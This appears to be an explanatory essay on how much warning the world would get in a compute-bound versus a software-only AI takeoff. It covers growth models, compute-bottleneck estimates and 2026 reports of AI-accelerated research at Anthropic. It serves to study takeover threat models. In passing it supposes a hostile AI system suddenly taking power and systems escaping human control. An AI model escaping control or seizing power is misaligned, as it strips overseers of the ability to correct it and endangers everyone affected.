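# Warning time in compute-bound and software-only AI takeoff

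## Two routes to runaway AI progress, and what warning time means

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any AI-driven acceleration that produces years' worth of advances in months or less.

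An AI takeoff could be compute-bound, with progress repeatedly having to wait for new chips, factories, data centres and power, or software-only, with better algorithms driving progress on hardware that companies already own. The compute-bound route should give the world more warning because new hardware takes a long time to arrive and is hard to hide. How much more depends on the inputs to AI progress and on what counts as warning.

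### What goes into AI progress

AI developers use compute, software and research labour. Compute is computing capacity for AI, meaning the chips and the power and buildings they need to run. The compute stock is all the AI compute installed and usable at a given date. Software progress is any gain in AI ability or efficiency that needs no additional compute. Better training algorithms are the standard example, but Chan and colleagues also include better data, cleaner code and better management of research. Research labour is choosing experiments, coding them and interpreting the results. People used to do all of this work, but AI systems now do part of it.

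In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, treats the overall level of AI as the product of training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. If a company triples its training compute and also finds an algorithm that gets twice as much out of each chip, the result is roughly what six times the compute would have given with the old algorithm. Researchers find these multipliers by testing ideas, which also takes compute.

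Cotra's arithmetic shows how much this structure dampens a speed-up in research labour. Suppose overall progress doubles in pace while training compute grows no faster than before. Because the multipliers are only one part of overall progress, they must grow more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding multipliers, the rate of discovery follows the square root of each, so finding multipliers two to three times as fast requires research labour that works four to nine times as fast. The equal weighting is a convenience, and a different weighting would change the numbers, but a modest speed-up in AI progress would still require a much larger speed-up in the work of the people and programs behind it.

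AI companies use their compute for research, for serving customers, and for the final training run, the long computation that produces a finished model. Research compute covers experiments and running AI systems that do research. It excludes the final training run, because a company can have plenty of chips for training and still have too few for experiments.

Chips can move between these uses, and Chan and colleagues estimate how much research labor such a move could supply. They calculate that OpenAI has enough compute for running models to produce about 10 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes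 AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. It also leaves out the compute that the AI researchers would need for experiments.

### How the loop closes

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems. Computer chips have a similar loop, since better chips run better chip-design tools. The AI loop may differ in how much of the work on the next generation the machines would do themselves.

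Several frictions slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, especially training runs, take time. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, a condition that growth models try to specify.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three loops by what AI improves and gives the delay in each. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training methods. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, though adjusting a finished model takes much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which existing factories need many months to learn to make and produce in quantity. In the chip production loop, AI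 and robots build more chip factories, and a factory takes years. Forethought expects the software loop to start first because the work is entirely digital, the AI companies hold records of how their own staff do it, and the short delay makes it the most rewarding place to begin.

### Two ends of a range

Compute-bound takeoff is accelerating AI progress whose pace depends on how fast new compute arrives. Software may improve quickly, but the improvements soon require larger experiments or training runs than the compute stock allows. Software-only takeoff is accelerating AI progress that would continue even if the compute stock stopped growing.

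That definition is hard to check because it depends on a hypothetical. As Chan and colleagues point out, compute grew quickly throughout the years from which researchers draw their estimates, so new hardware may have contributed to the fast software progress in those years. Rapid improvement in algorithms therefore doesn't by itself show which kind of takeoff is under way.

Most plausible futures lie between the ends. A company might get better chips out of existing factories, which requires new hardware but no new construction. Forethought also sketches three mixed histories:

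- In the gradual one, software and chip design together are too weak to accelerate progress. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and picks up only as AI and robots expand chip production.
- In the bumpy one, software races ahead until it has delivered about a thousandfold gain in effective compute, then slows, and a hardware-driven acceleration follows later.
- In the rapid one, software delivers a millionfold gain or more, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in chip-making so much that the hardware phase begins before anyone notices a lull.

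The bumpy history includes both routes, one after the other. The rapid one is a problem for anyone who counts on slow construction to hold back AI progress, because today's construction times would no longer apply.

### Ten times the compute, or one better algorithm

Suppose a company wants to do ten times as much AI research as it does now, but its chips are already fully used and it needs ten times the compute. It has to raise the money, order the chips, find sites, secure the power, put up the buildings and install everything. The time from deciding to add hardware to having it in use is the lead time. For large additions, Chan and colleagues describe manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

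The other company needs only a better algorithm, so it can start immediately on the chips it already has. If an AI system finds an improvement, engineers can begin a training run within days, and the company can use the new model in its research in about three months. If the improvement works on a model that is already trained, the wait is shorter.

Hardware lead time provides warning only when the need for the hardware arises after the alarm. If the company that needs more compute had ordered it two years ago, for reasons unrelated to any takeoff, the wait would already be over.

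### Where a warning starts and where it ends

Warning time is the interval between a recognisable sign of approaching runaway progress and the point after which nobody can steer it. Both ends are open to dispute. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, an earlier study of how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative, concedes that the start and end points of such measures are "pretty arbitrary". One of its measures runs from the year in which the world economy grows by 5% to the year in which it grows by 20%. Another runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a hostile system suddenly takes power, so people watching growth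 figures would have no warning.

A hypothetical example shows how the length of a warning depends on when it is taken to start and end. In January, AI doubles the pace of research inside one company. The company announces this in May, and the following January its systems escape human control. The warning lasts twelve months counted from the doubling, or eight counted from the announcement. If the only remedy is a law that takes six months to pass, legislators must begin by July, two months after the announcement.

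A real dispute of this kind took place in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the likely cause is AI doing AI research and not extra compute. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July already had. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a safety document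 for its newest released model, which it judged, with uncertainty, not to meet the threshold.

The gap between 15 July and 10 November is almost four months. That is short compared with the time it takes to build a chip factory but longer than the software loop's main delay, so disagreement over when the warning started could span a whole generation of models. Which sign counts as the warning matters just as much. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If that happens, anyone who waits for full automation will start counting the warning time late.

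The end of the interval moves too. Chan and colleagues write that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close", and they acknowledge that nobody has precisely defined when one begins. They add that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so a government would have to start well before the window closes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the end as something people can shift. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he ties loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. He wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors, with an exception for safety work, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. If a round of the software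 loop takes three months, a 90-day wait would roughly double it.

### A long warning that few people can see

How long a warning lasts is separate from how visible it is. A large data centre needs land, a grid connection and many suppliers, so outsiders learn about it, although they cannot tell from the building whether the chips inside serve customers or do research. A company can keep a better algorithm to itself. Chan and colleagues expect that substantial automation of AI research could happen without outsiders noticing, because companies use their new systems internally first.

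Anthropic's benchmark scores began to climb faster in October 2025, but METR's independent account did not come out until 5 November 2026. For about thirteen months, this sign of acceleration existed but few outsiders could have checked it. Some of the models that showed it most clearly were internal ones that the public had never used, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

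Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could show rivals how to go faster. Making a software warning more visible may therefore also shorten the warning time. Construction records carry much less of this risk, since a planning application for a data centre doesn't teach anyone how to train a model. One way to address the problem, which Amodei proposes for every frontier developer, is to have evaluators work inside the company and report without publishing its methods. These evaluators would still have to recognise the warning signs, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports is becoming harder as the models improve.

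The question has become pressing in late 2026 because AI companies say their own systems now do a real part of the research. Anthropic says AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. These findings resemble the start of a software-only takeoff but don't establish one. Rodriguez makes clear in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode about recursive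 self-improvement from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that Anthropic is using more compute than before, so the speed-up has not yet been tested without new hardware.

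## Growth models: when scarce compute caps progress and when it does not

Nobody has tested AI progress with compute held fixed, so economists use growth models to work out how software progress would behave under that condition and what would keep it accelerating.

### The software loop on fixed chips

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

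dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets out of each chip. dA/dt is how fast A rises, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort speeds up discovery. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, while at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

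Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so effort grows in proportion to A. Writing E = kA, with k a constant, turns the equation into

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

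The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative effort more than doubles software efficiency, which more than doubles the AI workforce, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that r is about 1.39. Software initially improves at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. Because growth accelerates, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. In the model, infinitely many doublings therefore occur within 16.65 months. Software is roughly a thousand times better than at the start after about 15.5 months, and all the remaining doublings take about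 five weeks.

Li and colleagues chose these values as an illustration and not as a forecast. Nor does the infinity at the end describe anything real. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in it, and treats it as a sign that some other process must take over first. (Ord also uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. It is a different number, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

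### When chips set the pace

If r is below 1, AI researchers still help, but each round of software improvement leads to a smaller one, so with fixed compute, software growth gradually fades.

If the compute stock is growing, effort depends on software multiplied by compute, and the growth rate of software settles at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of compute. At r = 0.5, the two grow equally fast. At r = 0.8, software grows four times as fast as compute, but if compute growth halves, software growth eventually halves too. Hardware lead times provide real warning in this case, because the number of chips on order gives some indication of how fast AI can improve a year or two later.

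Scarce compute restrains software growth less as r approaches 1. At r = 0.95, software's steady growth rate is nineteen times that of compute, and software growth takes a long time to slow to that rate. Over a year or two, this case would be hard to distinguish from one in which r is slightly above 1.

### How high fixed compute lets progress go

The equation so far has no place for the compute that experiments need. To include it, economists make research effort depend on both labour and compute, using a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

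Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The two factors of ½ give labour and compute equal weight. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, which is more commonly measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used, and a hundred times the labour with the same compute yields ten times the pace. At an elasticity below 1, the scarce input limits the pace.

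To find the limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow forever. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and what remains is (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −1, −0.5 and −0.2, the elasticity is 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83, and the pace of software progress can rise at most 2, 4 and 32 times. These ceilings come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson. The same formula shows how quickly more labour runs into them:

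| Research labour, compared with today | Pace at elasticity 0.5 | Pace at 0.67 | Pace at 0.83 | Pace at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |

If scarce compute caps software progress at twice today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take at least six months, however many AI researchers a company runs. With a cap of four times today's pace, it would take at least three months, about as long as training a new leading model, and people outside the company would still have time to notice and respond. With a cap of 32 times, it could take eleven days, and a company could fit eight years of progress into one three-month training run. A cap that high gives hardly any more warning than no cap.

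The ceiling limits how fast software can progress, and progress wouldn't stay at that limit. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once extra labour stops helping, software progress slows unless new chips arrive. Doubling research compute doubles the ceiling, so a company that has reached it needs more research chips to accelerate again, either new ones or ones moved from other work.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the equal weights. If compute had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.67 would fall from 4 to about 2. With a weight of 0.3, it would rise to 11.

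### Why the ceiling may be higher than it looks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used this kind of formula to argue against a software-only takeoff. It took an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing and concluded that the takeoff would stall before software efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that this elasticity implies a ceiling of about 6. He accepts the arithmetic but doubts that an elasticity estimated from manufacturing applies to AI research.

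One reason is that in many of the factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies only by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

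Economists tend to find higher elasticities of substitution over longer periods, and Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A car maker might need years to do that, but Davidson thinks millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips themselves. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson answers that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving.

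The sceptic's point has some support, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that help mainly in large training runs. If so, AI researchers with a fixed compute stock might have trouble finding or using the most valuable ideas. Earlier analyses of a software-only takeoff left out this possibility.

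Davidson gives most weight to two other arguments. First, he finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. With unlimited brilliant labour, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and tune all its software, and he thinks this would probably make progress at least ten times faster. Second, he argues that there are several ways to improve AI, including better use of small experiments and better software around existing models, and that the compute bottleneck would have to block all of them to stop a takeoff.

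He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0 (an elasticity between 0.83 and 1), and tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. In that range of ρ, he expects compute to matter little at first and a lot later, which mostly fits the table. With ten times the labour, the two ends of his range give almost the same result, but with a thousand times the labour they already differ by a factor of three.

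### Problems with the formula itself

Critics discussing Davidson's note online also objected that the formula treats labour and compute alike, so if scarce compute limits what labour can do, scarce labour must also limit what compute can do. Between 2012 and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the number of people doing frontier research by three or four. If the elasticity were well below 1, labour would have become so scarce that extra chips were nearly useless, and AI companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Instead, that share grew.

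Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a high elasticity. But it does not rule out a version in which the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. That number has hardly grown in a decade, so we would not expect labour to have become the bottleneck.

Another objection is based on a hypothetical company with OpenAI's chips, whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best people are only as good as OpenAI's typical employee. Most people would expect this company to progress much more slowly. But if improving the staff to today's level makes such a difference, it would be a strange coincidence for the gains to stop just above that level. Davidson considers this perhaps the strongest argument against a low ceiling, though not a decisive one. A defender of the ceiling can reply that the slow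 company would have more chips than it could use, while researchers at real companies constantly ask for more.

The formula also doesn't account for experiments that must run in sequence. If researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, progress depends on how many rounds they can fit into a day, and neither more labour nor more chips will help much. Davidson doubts that this limit would keep progress below ten times its current speed, but he expects it to have some effect.

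Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI companies directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their results were inconclusive. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts still disagree wildly about how much an influx of AI researchers would speed up progress.

### Why AI has to become both more capable and cheaper to run

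In the basic loop, AI labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this hard to believe because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. People can do any task, but AI can do only some. Software progress raises both capability, the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a chip delivers on those tasks. The numbers of people and chips are fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so tasks that lag behind hold back the rest.

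If only AI's efficiency improves quickly, AI can do its share of the tasks with very little compute, but the tasks that people still have to do limit research progress. At the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, automating half of the tasks can make research at most about six times as productive as the human staff alone, even when all the staff move to the remaining half. Automating 90% raises the limit to about 370 times. However efficient AI becomes, the limit rises further only if AI becomes able to do more of the tasks.

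When only capability improves quickly, AI learns to do more kinds of research, but the same chips have to cover all of them. If the chips can do the work of a thousand researchers and the company employs a thousand people, its total research capacity can't exceed that of two thousand researchers, even if AI can do almost everything. With a fixed compute stock, only efficiency gains add AI workers, so efficiency plays the role that population growth plays in ordinary economic models.

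Each effect has its own version of r. The return to efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return to capability is the equivalent figure for the limit that human work places on research. A software-only takeoff requires both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates. In Tadepalli's simulations, the return to efficiency is the smaller one in 80% of cases, and both exceed 1 in about half.

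Most public measures of AI track capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. In this growth model, such a measure could climb steeply while the loop was too weak to sustain itself. The price of getting a fixed quality of work from AI would be a more informative warning sign. Outsiders can partly observe it because some companies publish prices for running open models, and Tadepalli's main estimate of efficiency relies on such prices.

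The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments, so the ceilings in the table above could still stop the takeoff even if both returns exceed 1. It also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation.

### Following the feedback from one quantity to the next

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, using a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to the ones it affects. Each arrow is labeled with the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. Multiplying the numbers along a feedback path gives its strength. If the strengths of all the paths from better algorithms back to the discovery of further improvements add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without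 any extra people or chips.

The basic diagram has two paths. In the direct path, what researchers already know makes the next idea easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds algorithms faster. Suppose the direct path contributes 0.2, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, for a total of 0.8. Because the total is below 1, progress slows down. If better coding agents raised the 1.2 to 1.8, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

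The equation at the start of the section is a special case in which the direct path contributes 1−β and the core loop contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. The diagram shows how a loop that has started can stop, because any arrow can weaken if people, data, experiments, training compute or the compute for running AI researchers become scarce. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even full automation of AI research isn't enough for an explosion if ideas quickly become harder to find or some input runs short.

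They also expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce temporary spurts of progress. Imagine that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to nothing, the other half remains, so efficiency can at most double before progress stalls. AI may give the largest boosts where results take little compute to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller ones where they take a lot, such as designing a new kind of model.

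A temporary spurt and the start of a lasting takeoff could look the same for months, so a government that reacted to every acceleration would sometimes react to a false alarm. A government could also miss a real takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. If only the narrow ones take off, the economy may show little sign of it.

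The last version of their diagram lets compute grow. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. This could make a takeoff self-sustaining even if software progress alone is too weak, but each round would have to wait for new hardware, so there would be more warning, as in a compute-bound takeoff. Their rough calibration suggests that the core loop is getting stronger but can't yet sustain an acceleration.

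### How long one trip around the loop takes

In all the models so far, a better algorithm improves the AI workforce as soon as somebody finds it. But many improvements take effect only after the company has trained a new model from scratch. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, name training time and limited compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to a software-only takeoff. They think companies could work around the training time because better algorithms also make training more efficient, so each run could be shorter than the last.

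In the model from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), retraining slows the acceleration of a software-only takeoff but doesn't stop it. If the first training run takes 100 days, the takeoff lasts about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in total. If the first run takes 30 days, it lasts about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. Only very extreme assumptions give shorter times.

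These times cover the whole takeoff, so a warning that starts partway through would be shorter.

Ord studies the generation time, which is the time one trip around the loop takes. An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why it matters. Suppose AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let it achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. After four years, the speed is infinite. But this requires the rounds to become arbitrarily short. If every round takes at least a month, at most forty-eight rounds fit into four years, so the speed is still finite no matter how large each improvement is.

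Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. He thinks growth would probably speed up from its present rate to a much faster steady rate, stay there for a while, and then level off.

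Li and colleagues get a similar but more precise result by changing the basic equation so that today's AI researchers run on the software of a few months ago. Any fixed delay, however short, then prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time. If the delay is three months, for example, the size of the workforce over the next three months depends only on software that already exists, so discoveries made in that time can't speed up research until later.

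Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, the logarithm of the software level eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had reached 100 times its starting level would reach 10,000 times after 6.4 months and 100 million times after another 6.4 months. With a one-month delay, each step would take about two months.

The minimum warning time that a delay guarantees is therefore proportional to the number of rounds that remain. If loss of control comes three model generations after the alarm, a three-month training cycle leaves nine months of warning and a one-month cycle leaves three. For this reason, Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their generations take. The minimum also depends on how much progress requires a new model. Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a loop with an additional,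 instantaneous path, and improving a finished model or the software around it gives a company something close to such a path.

Companies could also slow the loop deliberately. In the model without a delay, diverting a fixed half of the AI workforce to safety research would make the run-up to the infinity about 2.6 times as long, 44 months instead of 16.65, but wouldn't prevent the infinity.

### How much time is left when the acceleration becomes visible

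Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish a software-only takeoff from steady exponential growth. They give their observer every advantage. The observer sees each improvement as it arrives, knows how often improvements normally come, and knows how much each one would speed up the next if the loop had taken hold. The observer decides once the risk of error is below 5% in either direction. The results depend on how large a typical improvement is:

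| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed to decide | Months until the decision | Months left afterwards (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |

The observer notices with about 60% of the expected time left if progress consists of many small steps, but with only a week or two left if it consists of a few breakthroughs. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the data that companies publish don't directly measure the size of a typical improvement.

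The figures assume no retraining delay and measure the time until software becomes infinitely good in the model. A delay would add time at the end. But people would probably lose control well before that point, and no real observer sees every improvement, especially from outside the company, so both factors would shorten the warning. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the absolute number of months.

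In this model, watching for longer doesn't make the end date easier to predict, because the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only as fast as the remaining time itself. Li and colleagues conclude that plans should follow the current doubling time of software efficiency rather than fixed dates. A safety review, for instance, would take place every time software efficiency doubles, even when that happens every few weeks.

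## Past data and experiments: can research labour replace compute?

The growth models don't give values for the two numbers that determine whether a takeoff has to wait for new chips: the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, and r, the returns to software research. Economists have tried to estimate both from AI companies' spending and the history of algorithms. METR has studied a public contest in which people, and lately AI systems, compete to train a small language model as fast as possible.

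### What companies bought as compute became cheaper

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu infer the elasticity from companies' purchasing decisions. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company will buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace people with compute, and hardly any more if it needs the two in fixed proportions. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and compute per employee rises by 2%, the elasticity is 2.

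Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that AI contributed no research labour in those years, which seems safe up to 2023 but less so for 2024.

In the raw-compute version, one of two models fit to the data, research effort depends on staff and total research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. Scarce compute would then put no ceiling on progress, and a software-only takeoff would depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

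In the frontier-experiment version, research effort depends on staff and on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. If a company buys ten times as much research compute but its leading models also need ten times as much compute to train, it can run only as many of these experiments as before. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

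The choice of how to measure research compute can reverse the answer, as a made-up example shows. Over several years, a company's wages double, the price of compute falls to a quarter, and its training runs grow a hundredfold. It keeps the same number of staff and buys a hundred times as much research compute. Raw compute became eight times cheaper relative to staff, and the company bought a hundred times as much per person, which implies an elasticity of about 2.2 and looks like strong substitution. But if we count near-frontier experiments instead, each one now costs 25 times as much, or 12.5 times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs exactly as many per person. That implies an elasticity of zero, which looks like fixed proportions.

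Whitfill and Wu found this pattern at the real companies. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute.

The data for the raw-compute version are better. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure.

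The frontier-experiment version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the estimate can reflect only changes in headcount. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

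Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include product and operations staff. The wage data are reliable for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, but much of the rest comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Almost everything in the data grew over the same decade, so another growing quantity could explain part of the result.

The gap between the two versions remains in most of the checks. With only DeepMind's data, the raw-compute estimate is 2.30 and the other is −0.01. With data from 2020 onwards, they are 1.49 and −0.77. Calculating compute prices differently, however, lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89. This changes the result of the growth formula, because any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on progress, although Whitfill and Wu call the estimate qualitatively similar. But with equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling at 0.89 is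 about 300 times today's pace, which is too high to give any useful warning. For warning time, the difference between 0.89 and 2.58 therefore matters much less than the difference between either of them and zero.

Even an elasticity of zero might not stop a takeoff. The frontier-experiment version includes a multiplier for how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same compute. A constant multiplier does not affect the estimate, but AI researchers might extrapolate better than people do, which would raise the limit set by compute without any new chips. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Nobody knows whether such predictions work for most of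 the properties researchers care about.

### Estimates of r from past algorithmic progress

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and cumulative effort doubles every twelve, r is about 1.3. Most of the figures Eth and Davidson use come from a survey summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later added estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

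| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Tadepalli, from Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Tadepalli, from Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – | Eth and Davidson |
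| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | – | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but several ranges include 1. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition because the other fields are further from modern AI. The chess programs, for example, don't use the neural networks behind today's models, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs, not how much compute.

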